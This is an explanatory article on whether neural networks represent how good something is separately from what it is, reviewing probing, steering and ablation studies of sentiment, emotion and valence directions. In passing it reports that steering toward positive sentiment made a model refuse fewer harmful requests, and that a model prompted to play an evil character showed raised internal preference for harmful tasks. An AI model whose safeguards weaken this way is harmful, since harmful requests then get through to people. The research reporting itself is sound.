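# Do neural networks encode how good a thing is separately from what it is?

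## What would it mean for a network to encode "how good" apart from "what it is"?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit the training data. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. When it processes the word "poison", the numbers it computes carry information about what poison is, such as that it stops organs working. They may also carry information about how bad poison is. A researcher could read or change this evaluation on its own if the network encodes it separately from the description, but not if the network mixes the two together.

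Concept identity is what a thing is, including its descriptive properties, such as a poison's colour or chemical formula. The evaluative component is the part of the network's internal state that varies with how good or bad the thing is considered to be. Valence is a thing's position on a scale from bad or unpleasant to good or pleasant.

### Activations and directions

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored list of numbers for each one. A stack of layers then updates these lists in turn. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens, and after the last layer the model converts the final list into a probability for every token that could come next (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). A token's list at a given layer is called its activation, or hidden state. "Bad" starts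 out with the same list wherever it appears, but a few layers later its activation in "not too bad actually" can differ a lot from its activation in "a bad smell".

An activation with three entries is a point in ordinary space, and one with 4,000 entries is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow in that space along which some property increases or decreases. We measure how far an activation lies along a direction by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the results. This sum, the dot product, is zero when the activation and the direction are at right angles.

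The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent properties as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its appeal to a 2013 finding that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". The strong version, that networks represent every property this way, is false. Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version, that some properties are directions, has a lot of support, though Lee and colleagues complain that almost nothing could refute it. They want every claim of this kind to specify the model, layer, property and dataset.

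An experiment with the board game Othello shows why the choice of property matters. Researchers trained a small network on game records, then looked for a direction separating black pieces from white ones and got 62–75% accuracy. When they looked for "my piece" versus "your piece" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. Similarly, a network might have no clean direction for "good" but a very clean one for "good for the person in this sentence".

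### Finding a direction and using it

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activation values. The researcher collects activations h for examples with known labels, then fits weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b predicts the label. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this as a prominent way of analysing language models, with well-known limits. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the model depends on it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Accuracy should also be compared with a control, such as the same probe trained on randomised labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a failed probe is weak evidence that the property is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

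Difference of means is simpler than training a probe. It subtracts the average activation for bad things from the average for good things. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the mean difference ignores how widely examples vary within each class, while a good probe discounts the directions in which they vary a lot for other reasons. If positive reviews run slightly longer than negative ones, and length varies enormously in both groups, the mean difference will include some effect of length, which a good probe will mostly cancel out.

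In practice the two can be almost the same. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed both from adjectives in template film reviews, using the first layer of GPT-2, a small model. Their cosine similarity was 0.991, where 1 means the arrows point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

Unlike probing, which only reads activations, steering changes them by adding a multiple of a direction while the model runs, with the weights unchanged. Tigges and colleagues gave a model the opening of a glowing film review and pushed its activations toward the negative end of the sentiment direction. The continuations became increasingly negative but stayed mostly coherent. Ablation removes something to see what the model loses. Ablating a direction d of length 1 means replacing each activation h with h − (h · d)d, which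 sets its component along d to zero. Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews.

Steering tests whether a direction is enough to change the model's output, and ablation tests whether the model can produce that output without it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports a direction that switches a model's output from one language to another, but deleting that direction doesn't fully erase the choice of language, so the model must also hold that information elsewhere.

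### Four things called evaluation

Research on how networks represent "good" and "bad" covers at least four properties. One is the tone of a text, which Tigges and colleagues studied. Tone belongs to the words and can differ from the quality of the thing they describe. A rave review of a terrible film has positive tone, and a pharmacology handbook's entry on cyanide has almost no tone.

Another is conventional value, or what people generally call good or bad. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) had five annotators compare 242 pairs of short phrases, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. The researchers kept 227 pairs. One requirement was that at least four annotators pick the phrase intended as better. A model could encode this kind of value as a fact about human opinion, just as it encodes the fact that Paris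 is the capital of France.

The same researchers also prompted the model for a verdict by adding "is morally" to a phrase and checking whether the model favoured a word like "justified" or "wrong" as the continuation. Verdicts are easy to score, but the wording of the prompt affects the measurement. Some internal features that Liga and colleagues had identified as moral turned out to respond mostly to the word "morally" itself.

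The last kind of "how good" is the model's own preference among options. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered models two tasks at a time, recorded which one they completed, and used the choices to score each task. They define an evaluative representation as one that encodes how favourable an object is to the model in its current context, and contrast it with a descriptive one. That an ice cream is good is evaluative, while that it is cold is descriptive. A model's preferences can change even when public opinion of the tasks does not. When a prompt told one model to play an evil character, its internal preference reading for harmful tasks rose above the reading for harmless ones.

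In ordinary text, the four properties mostly agree. People describe cruelty in negative words and condemn it when asked, and chat models usually refuse to help with it. A direction found using one property can therefore score well on the others without representing them. An experimenter has to build cases where the properties conflict to find out which one the direction represents.

### Four grades of separation

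"Encoded separately" can mean several things, and the evidence needed is different for each.

1. **Readable.** A linear probe tells good from bad on fresh examples of the same kinds as its training data.
2. **Transferable.** The same direction works for new concepts, meaning kinds of thing absent from the training data. A direction found with meals also sorts films.
3. **Independent.** The evaluative direction is geometrically independent of descriptive ones such as hot–cold or large–small.
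4. **Separately editable.** A researcher can change the evaluative component so that the model goes on to treat the thing as better or worse, while recognition stays intact: the model can still identify the thing, define it and answer factual questions about it.

Braun describes a similar series of progressively stronger properties. A direction may track a feature in some contexts, keep doing so across contexts and languages, grow with the feature's strength, and stay at right angles to the directions of other features. Braun calls these criteria idealised and notes that meeting them partially is often enough for steering. He also links the ability to change two features independently to their directions being at right angles. This is true of the readings at the layer where the edit happens, but it doesn't determine what later layers do with the edited activation.

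### A toy example

Here are two ways a network whose activations have three entries might represent four inputs: a good meal, a bad meal, a good film and a bad film.

| Input | Shared direction | Concept-bound |
|---|---|---|
| Good meal | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Bad meal | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Good film | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Bad film | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, −1) |

In both versions, the first entry marks whether the thing is a meal or a film. In the shared version, the second entry encodes how good the thing is, for meals and films alike. Good meal minus bad meal is (0, 2, 0), and so is good film minus bad film. Subtracting (0, 2, 0) from the good meal gives the bad meal and leaves the first entry unchanged.

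The concept-bound version stores the value of meals in the second entry and the value of films in the third. The probe (0, 1, 1) scores both good things 1 and both bad things −1, so a researcher who tested only this probe would report a direction for "good". But the direction learned on meals alone is (0, 2, 0), which scores both films 0.

Steering fails here too. Adding (0, 1, 1) to the bad film gives (−1, 1, 0), which the probe scores as good. But the film's own value entry has only gone from bad to neutral, and the activation now combines "film" with the mark of a good meal, a combination no real input produces. Nobody can predict what later layers would do with it.

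Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure this contrast with an abstraction score α, the cosine similarity between a property's directions in two contexts. It is 1 in the shared version and 0 in the concept-bound one. They show that applying one context's direction in another gives an error rate of approximately Φ(−αD/2σ), where D is the distance between the good and bad averages in the new context, σ is the spread of the scores there, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When α is 0, the error rate is 50%, which is chance.

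Some real image networks behave like the concept-bound version. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 image models on changes such as clean to dirty, in settings such as kitchens, carpets and swimming pools. Within one setting, a change had a consistent direction in 99.1% of cases. Across settings, the direction carried over detectably in only 52.2%. For cleanliness, it failed to carry over in 11 of 12 pairs of settings in one model trained on labelled images, but in only one pair in CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. They call this failure fragmented linearity, and found less of it in models whose directions within each setting were stronger.

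Value can also be present in a form that no linear probe can detect. Let the first entry be 1 for soup and −1 for ice cream, and let the second be 1 for hot and −1 for cold. The good things are hot soup, (1, 1), and cold ice cream, (−1, −1). The bad things are cold soup, (1, −1), and melted ice cream, (−1, 1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. No other linear probe can separate the groups either. Within each group the two weighted sums cancel when added, so scoring both good things above zero requires the constant b to be positive, while scoring both bad things below zero requires it to be negative. Multiplying the two entries does separate the groups, because the product is 1 for good things and −1 for bad ones, and a network with nonlinear layers can compute something equivalent.

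A harder problem arises when identity and value always vary together. Suppose every poison in the data is bad and every other substance is good, and the network represents kind in one entry and value in another, so that poisons are at (−1, −1) and everything else is at (1, 1). Probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all score perfectly, though the first uses only kind and the second only value. The difference of means is (2, 2), which combines kind and value equally.

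*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) describes the milder form of this, in which properties tend to occur together, so the directions calculated from group averages partly align even if the underlying directions are at right angles. In the toy network, if kind and value match in nine cases out of ten, with both split evenly, the difference of means for value is (1.6, 2) instead of (0, 2). The paper corrects for this with a regression on all the labelled properties at once, which cut the average overlap between 256 visual directions from 0.171 to 0.111. The correction requires some exceptions. If no poison is ever good, no statistical method can determine how much each property contributes, and the researcher has to find or write exceptions, such as a poison that shrinks a tumour.

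### Why a clean reading doesn't guarantee a clean edit

A probe may detect a property that the model doesn't use, because it picks up any activity that predicts the label, including activity that later layers ignore. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested this by restricting probes to the directions in which a change has the largest effect downstream. Steering improved by a median of 118% on Gemma and 17% on Llama, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. For sentiment and truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker also found that the best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. The best steering directions tended to be closer to the difference of means.

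There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. A probe turns an activation into a score, and a steering vector moves one activation to another. Rewriting the activations in stretched or slanted coordinates changes the two lists by different rules, so using one as the other requires an extra assumption about geometry.

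Being able to read a signal on new kinds of prompts doesn't guarantee that steering with it will change the model's behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a signal in Gemma for whether an earlier gain or loss was already realised. The signal could still be read on prompts unlike those used to find its direction, but pushing activations along that direction did not reliably change the model's risk choices.

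Geometric independence, where the directions for two concepts are at right angles, is weak evidence that a network encodes them separately, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway. In 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. Lee and colleagues note that this weakened earlier claims to have found meaningful right angles between concepts. Right angles also aren't necessary for reading two concepts separately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives an example in which "cat" is at (1, 0) and "happy" is at (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) responds to cat and gives 0 for happy, and the probe (0, 1) does the reverse.

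Angles can also depend on an arbitrary choice of how to write the model's weights. At certain points inside the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, one can rewrite the weights so that the angles change but every output stays the same. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles measured at those points are not facts about the model. This particular rewrite doesn't change the main activations, so the objection doesn't apply to angles measured in them.

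A deeper problem is that later layers can combine what an earlier layer keeps separate. A model might tell edible mushrooms from toadstools partly by checking its "bad" reading. Raising the value would then make it classify a toadstool as an edible mushroom, even if value and kind were at right angles. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports something similar in medical question answering, where 88% of a readable signal for one type of error overlapped with activity the model needed for the task, and erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. When steering one property also changes another, researchers call the side effect spillover. Braun cites a closely related case, in which steering a model toward positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

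### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) offers four measures that make part of this testable. The measures use a subspace, which is a direction or a set of directions. Applied to value and identity, retention would be how accurately a probe reads value inside the value subspace. Leakage would be how accurately a probe reads value in the remainder, which is what is left of the activation after removing that subspace. Purity would be the error rate of a probe that tries to read identity inside the value subspace, so higher is better. Interference would be the error rate for identity in the remainder, so lower is better. The reference points are the accuracy of a probe on the whole activation and the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

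They demonstrated this on how BERT, an older language model, represents gender and profession in short biographies. They compared a subspace built from probe weights with one from LEACE, a method for removing a concept from activations.

| Subspace | Retention (%) | Leakage (%) | Purity (%) | Interference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, probe weights | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
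| Gender, ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession, probe weights | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The gender probe found a direction in BERT that predicts gender almost perfectly, but after that direction was deleted, the rest of the representation still predicted gender almost perfectly. BERT therefore encodes gender more than once. A network might encode good versus bad redundantly too, so deleting a direction that predicts it very well might not remove the information.

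The results are also lopsided. Removing gender barely affected profession, while removing profession with LEACE raised errors about gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. This is partly because gender takes up only one dimension, and a single number can't hold much information about 28 professions. A single good–bad direction would likewise get high purity almost automatically, because one number isn't enough to identify one thing among thousands.

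Retention corresponds to the readable grade. Purity and interference correspond to independence, and they are better tests of it than angles because they test what a probe can recover. Leakage matters for editing because it shows whether an edit would affect all of the linearly readable value or only one copy. Transfer depends on the choice of test data. When Naowarat and colleagues built a subspace for speaker identity from 40 voices and tested it on 40 others, retention was 48.9%, compared with 79.9% for the whole activation.

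None of the four measures tests separate editing, because each one trains a new probe on altered activations without running the rest of the model. They can also pass a case that should fail. In the concept-bound toy network, if we take (0, 1, 1) as the value subspace and remove it, the good meal becomes (1, 0.5, −0.5) and the good film (−1, −0.5, 0.5), while the bad meal becomes (1, −0.5, 0.5) and the bad film (−1, 0.5, −0.5), the same pattern as in the soup and ice cream example. A standard probe fitted to all four points gives them the same score, so leakage looks ideal, but a probe fitted to the meals alone still separates good from bad perfectly.

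## Can good and bad be read from a network's activations with a linear probe?

Yes, this is fairly easy. Researchers have found directions in language, image and sound networks that separate positive from negative inputs, sometimes without labeled examples. It's less clear what these directions measure. They might track how good a thing is, emotional words, or which kinds of thing are present.

### A sentiment direction from sixty adjectives

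In the best-known study, Tigges and colleagues (2023) looked for sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They filled a film review template with pairs of words such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or "horrible" and "hated", and collected the activations at 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives.

They then computed a direction in five ways. Difference of means and a linear probe use the labels. Two other methods work without labels. One splits the activations into two clusters, and the other finds the direction along which the activations vary most. The fifth, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until swapping the component along it changes the model's answers as much as possible. Any two of the five directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, while the similarity between a random direction and any of the five was at most 0.024. The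 adjectives differed in little besides sentiment, so it is less surprising that the methods without labels found similar directions.

The direction also worked on ordinary web text, where its classifications of the tokens with the most extreme readings matched GPT-4's in 78–89% of cases, depending on the method. In 27 negated phrases such as "don't doubt it", the reading at the negated word usually changed sign between the first and tenth layers, so by the tenth layer it reflected the context as well as the word's usual tone.

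To test whether the model uses the direction, the researchers ran the model on a positive and a negative review and swapped only the part of the activations that lies along the direction. On template reviews, the direction from distributed alignment search reversed the model's answer every time, and the difference of means did so 82% of the time. On real film reviews, the rates fell to 53.5% and 17%, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. A direction found with sixty adjectives therefore still affects answers on natural text, though simpler versions such as the difference of means lose most of their effect.

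The researchers also found sentiment in the activations at tokens that have no sentiment of their own, such as commas. In short stories where John loves parties and Mark hates them, the model had to predict how one of them would feel about a gala. Swapping the activations at the commas after "loves parties" and "hates parties" reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 37%, about as much as swapping those at the words before the commas and leaving the commas unchanged (38%). The model also copied the information to the repeated name near the end of the story. When the researchers put 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the full stop mattered more than the phrase, so an edit applied only to "hates" would miss much of the information the model uses.

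The 76% loss of above-chance accuracy comes from an experiment on real reviews that Pythia had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Deleting the direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, a loss of 38 of the 50 points above chance. Deleting it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, and deleting random directions lowered it by less than one.

Tigges and colleagues doubted that they had found a universal direction. It might be the main component of several narrower ones, each used for a different task. They also couldn't say whether the model has one scale from bad to good or separate directions for bad and good, because they had found another direction for emotionally loaded words, whether positive or negative. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y points to positive words and x − y to negative ones, so the two descriptions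 fit the same data. The two ends of the scale don't always behave alike, though. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that negative emotion words ended up more readable from the activations than positive ones in all six versions of a model family.

### A valence axis without positive or negative labels

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) found a direction for valence without labelling anything as positive or negative. Radwan ran a language model on about 50 short passages for each of nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral. Averaging the activations at each passage's last token within each category gave nine averages, μ₁ to μ₉, with an overall mean μ. The valence axis is the direction along which the nine averages spread out most, which is the unit vector v that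 maximizes the sum of ((μᵢ − μ) · v)².

On film reviews, the axis from Llama-3-8B reached an AUC of 0.772. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on 6,920 labelled reviews reached 0.828. The axis's AUC fell to 0.612 with ten passages per emotion, and to 0.5 with the nine emotion words alone.

The recipe doesn't use valence, so it works only if pleasantness is the biggest difference among the nine averages, which isn't true in every network. Radwan also tried it on a network that processes EEG recordings (electrical brain activity) of people watching emotional videos. Joy and fear scored almost the same, at +0.71 and +0.69, so the axis had picked up something like arousal, the intensity of an emotion. Its AUC for valence was 0.512, and Radwan replaced it with an axis fitted to pleasant and unpleasant labels.

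The unlabelled recipe did work for images and sounds. The image axis correlated with human valence ratings at 0.636, and the sound axis reached an AUC of 0.906. Radwan then fitted a two-parameter classifier (slope and threshold) to the text readings and applied it to the other three networks. It scored 0.961 on images, 0.764 on sounds and 0.828 on EEG.

Radwan's experiment shows that four networks each have a direction for valence, one of them found with labels. It can't show that the four kinds of data share a single direction, because Radwan builds a separate axis in each network before applying a classifier from another. Switching classifiers changes only the slope and threshold applied to that axis. AUC depends only on how the examples are ranked, and the ranking stays the same as long as the slope is positive. Images therefore score 0.961 whether the classifier comes from text, sound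 or EEG.

Models that process text and images in the same activation space allow a more direct comparison. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for six emotions from stories and again from pictures. In three such models, the story and picture directions for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15–0.31. But when a model processed a photograph of a face, adding a story direction changed how the model classified the expression about as effectively as adding a picture direction, so the modest similarity understates how much the directions have in common. The steering was also fairly selective, changing the emotion answer on 47% of faces and the gender answer on 2% in one model.

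### What the ablations measure

Radwan also deleted the valence axis at every layer and token. Accuracy on film reviews fell by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, which ended at 50.5%, about chance. Deleting random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average.

The accuracy loss in Qwen3-8B resembles the Pythia result, but it measures the performance of a separate classifier rather than the model's own answers. Radwan trained the classifier on normal activations and then applied it to the altered ones, so it can fail even when the information survives. If activations have a large average value along the axis, deleting the axis shifts every score by the same amount, and the classifier may start calling every review positive. Refitting the classifier after the deletion would show how much sentiment information was left.

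The steering results are another reason for caution. Adding the axis changed the sentiment of generated text in Llama and Mistral models, with correlations of 0.32–0.45 between steering strength and sentiment. The correlation was below 0.05 in Qwen and Gemma models, including Qwen3-8B, which had the largest ablation loss.

Random directions are also a weak control because they are nearly at right angles to almost any activation, so deleting one changes very little. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this in two small Qwen2.5 models, following up Radwan's study and work on emotion vectors that influence the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude. A probe that used only the readings along eight emotion directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 89% and 91% accuracy.

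They then removed just enough of the space these directions span to change the activations as much as deleting a random space of the same dimension would. On tweets, this lowered the score of the models' own answers by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than the random deletion did. On film reviews, the difference was under 0.7 points and not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues' comparison is fairer, but it tests a partial deletion at a single layer, so it doesn't show how a full deletion would affect the answers.

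| Study | What was deleted | Where | What classified the text afterwards | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues, Pythia-2.8b | A direction fitted to change the model's answers | Every token and layer | The model | 38 |
| Radwan, Qwen3-8B | The axis from nine emotion averages | Every token and layer | A separate classifier | 37.2 |
| Khan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, tweets | Part of the space of eight emotion directions | Text tokens at one layer | The model | 1.1 more than the random control |

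The Pythia experiment is still the best evidence of the three that a model's own answers depend on a sentiment direction. The direction was fitted to affect the model's answers, but on template reviews rather than the real reviews used in the test.

### When perfect separation means little

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) reports a perfect probe score, but it is the least informative score in this area. Gemma-2-9B played a game in which it picked 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. Some prompts added that picking 3 would cause momentary pain, and others that picking 2 would bring pleasure. They gave the strength of the feeling as a number from 1 to 10 or as one of eight descriptions, such as "mild". A linear probe on the last token's activations separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts with an AUC of 1.00, starting in the first layers.

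Every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and every pleasure prompt contains the word "pleasure". The prompts all end the same way, so the last token starts out with the same activation in each. Either word can first affect that activation in the first layer's attention. The probe already succeeded at that point, as we'd expect if it detected only which word had appeared and not an evaluation.

The probe would probably have succeeded even with meaningless labels, because Bianco and Shiller tested it on the same prompts they fitted it to. Their scales allow only 36 different prompts, while an activation in this model has more than 3,500 entries. When there are fewer points than dimensions, a weighted sum can almost always separate the points perfectly, whatever their labels. In three dimensions, for example, a flat plane can split the four corners of a triangular pyramid into any two groups.

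A word-count baseline helps check whether a probe is detecting only vocabulary. The researcher fits the same kind of probe to counts of the words in each prompt instead of the network's activations. If the counts predict the label as well as the activations do, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the network encodes anything beyond vocabulary. Bianco and Shiller's baseline had an AUC of 0.259, which is worse than guessing, or 0.741 with its answers reversed. They acknowledge that this is a substantial signal and that perfect separation may reflect surface wording. But counting the word "pain" is enough to sort these prompts without error, so a working baseline should have reached 1.00. The gap between 0.741 and 1.00 therefore isn't evidence that the network encodes more than vocabulary.

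To keep probes from relying on emotional words, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used short clinical stories with no words from lists covering six emotions and at most one plainly positive or negative word. Probes still distinguished the emotions with AUCs of 0.93–0.99. This rules out simple detection of the listed words, but a story about a funeral could pass the check and still contain "coffin". Emotional stories may also be more vivid than neutral ones, so a probe could detect vividness instead of emotion. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of 480 test items, therefore includes vivid stories without emotion, which a probe for vividness would misclassify as emotional.

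Bianco and Shiller also steered the model along the difference between the pleasure and pain averages. They measured its score for "2" minus its score for "3", which started at 1.25, making "2" about 3.5 times as likely. Steering weakly had no effect. At the most sensitive site, the largest strengths changed the margin by +2.00 or −2.19, and the decrease was enough to shift the average preference to "3". At one layer the effect was reversed, and removing the direction from the main activations lowered the margin by only 0.125. A direction chosen to act directly on the two digits changed the margin by about 50 or more at the same strengths.

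The design makes the weak effect hard to interpret. Pain makes 3 less attractive and pleasure makes 2 more attractive, so both favour 2. With numerical strengths, the model picked 2 in 99% of pain trials and 98% of pleasure trials. There's no clear reason why a direction that separates pain from pleasure should control the answer when both lead to the same answer.

### Why valence is easier to read than arousal

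Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026), in *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, used a method that makes it harder for a probe to score well by memorising. They took 200 common words for feelings in each of English, Spanish, French and Mandarin, in sentences from personal stories, and trained a probe to predict published ratings of each word's valence and arousal. The probe receives the ratings in batches and predicts each new batch from the earlier ones. Its score is the number of bits needed to correct its errors. When a property is easy to read from the activations, the probe learns it from few examples, so correcting its errors takes fewer bits.

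Valence was easier to recover than arousal in all three models they tested. One likely reason is that valence matters more in emotional text, as the success of Radwan's recipe on language models also suggests. The ratings may also contribute. Valence ratings varied more than arousal ratings in all four languages, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.22 in English on a scale from 0 to 1. If the errors in the two sets of ratings are about equally large, they account for a larger share of the variation in the arousal ratings, which makes arousal harder to recover.

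For French and Spanish words, probes recovered the ratings of the English translations more easily than the ratings of the words themselves, which Ries and colleagues attribute to the models' focus on English. But native speakers didn't rate the whole French list, and its valence scores barely vary, so the labels may partly explain the result. The pattern didn't appear in Mandarin. These probes recover people's opinions of words and don't measure the model's own preferences.

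Image networks' activations sometimes predict arousal slightly better than valence. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) used them to predict people's ratings of photographs. The average correlation was 0.663 for valence and 0.688 for arousal, even though individual raters agreed with each other more about valence.

### Value computed from content

Conwell and colleagues studied networks trained to recognise objects, without any emotional labels. They recorded the networks' responses to 900 photographs, fitted a weighted sum of those responses to human ratings, and tested it on photographs left out of the fitting. The predictions were most accurate for beauty, with a correlation of 0.746. Predictions from untrained copies of the same networks were far less accurate.

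A linear probe can predict human ratings of valence even if the network doesn't encode value. Suppose a network has one direction for snakes, one for puppies and one for sunsets. A regression on human ratings could give snakes a weight of −2, puppies +2 and sunsets +1, and it would then predict the valence of new photographs of all three quite well. The evaluation would be in the weights, which come from the human ratings, and the network would only identify what is in each photograph. Conwell and colleagues themselves write of "statistical proxies of affect".

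Several of their results fit this explanation. The deepest layers gave the best predictions, and of 24 visual tasks used to train networks, recognising objects and scenes produced the most useful activations. Predictions also carried over poorly to new kinds of picture. When a formula for beauty was fitted to landscapes, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.46 with ratings of landscapes from another collection, and 0.31 across that collection's categories. For a formula fitted to faces, the correlation was 0.055. A shared direction for beauty should have predicted ratings better, although the landscape result does not rule out a common component.

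CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, did better than networks trained on images alone. The best version accounted for 87% of the predictable variation in ratings, against 73% for the best image-only network. CLIP's training probably included evaluations, since a caption may include a word like "beautiful". But CLIP was also trained on far more images, and when the training images were the same, adding captions gave an advantage of less than five percentage points.

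Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, found units in an object-recognition network that responded most strongly to unpleasant pictures in two separate collections. Silencing these units reduced the score for recognising unpleasant pictures from 0.62 to 0.13 on one collection, while silencing random units had almost no effect. But the researchers had replaced the network's object-naming layer with one trained to recognise emotion, so they didn't test whether the network could still name objects. Silencing the units should make the network worse at recognising snakes and wounds if they are really detectors for those things, but not if they encode unpleasantness separately.

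## Is the good-bad direction independent of descriptive qualities?

Even if a network has a direction for value that works for snakes, films and soup, that direction could overlap with descriptive qualities such as softness or size. Shifting the network's representation of a thing toward "better" would then also shift it toward "softer". People's judgments of value and descriptive qualities overlap in this way.

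In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues used a method called the semantic differential, in which people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as soft–hard, warm–cold and ugly–beautiful. Ratings on different scales are often correlated. For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big. Three numbers per word are enough to reproduce much of the variation across dozens of scales. Osgood called them evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). Evaluation accounts for the most variation.

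The same three dimensions appeared in many countries. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) matches them to the valence, dominance and arousal of emotion research. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) used a model that places several languages in one space and found that the valence direction was largely the same across languages, while arousal differed more.

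### The same pattern in token embeddings

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for Osgood's pattern in token embeddings, the lists of numbers a model looks up before its first layer. They compared three Gemma-3 models with a survey of 1,750 Americans, using 301 words and 28 scales. To get a direction for each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the ten. A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its embedding and this direction.

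The scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Using so few words may explain some of the weaker correlations. In *Emo-H2A* (2026), a study of a robot face driven by a language model, the directions for valence, arousal and dominance were unstable when built from few words and stabilised at about 50 words.

Many pairs of the 28 directions had cosine similarities below 0.05, but many others had similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, much higher than random directions would have. Two directions tended to be more similar when people's ratings on the corresponding scales went together more closely, with a correlation of 0.76 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

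Principal component analysis finds the combination of scales that varies most from word to word, then the most variable combination uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first three components accounted for 40–55% of the variation in the words' scores. If the 28 scales were unrelated and varied equally, three components would account for about 11%. The first component was evaluation in all three models, with good–bad as its strongest scale. The second was closer to vibrancy than to potency, with "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other, and the third was roughly activity. Good–bad is therefore the main thing the scales have in common.

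Overlap between two directions does not always show that the network links value to description. "Soft" can describe a pillow or a temperament, and a token has one stored embedding for both senses, so some of the overlap between soft–hard and kind–cruel may come from the double meaning. "Kind" and "cruel" also differ in both value and description, as do their synonyms. A direction built from such pairs would contain some of the good–bad direction even if the network encoded value completely separately from texture, speed and size. Overlap between good–bad and a scale like fast–slow is better evidence of such a link.

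### Making "winter" more beautiful

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline tested whether the overlaps affect a model's answers by asking models whether they associated a word such as "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel". They supplied the start of the answer so that the next word would be one of the two, and compared the two words' probabilities. They repeated this with ten pairs of opposites per scale, presenting each pair in both orders. Then they moved the embedding of "winter" toward "beautiful" by 35% of its length, restored its original length and asked again.

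The model became more likely to call winter kind. Across all pairs of scales, the spillover grew with the cosine similarity between the two directions. In the smallest model, spillover averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

Geometry guarantees part of this result. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding one unit of the first always raises the reading along the second by 0.3. The experiment adds the finding that the model's answer, many layers later, follows that change.

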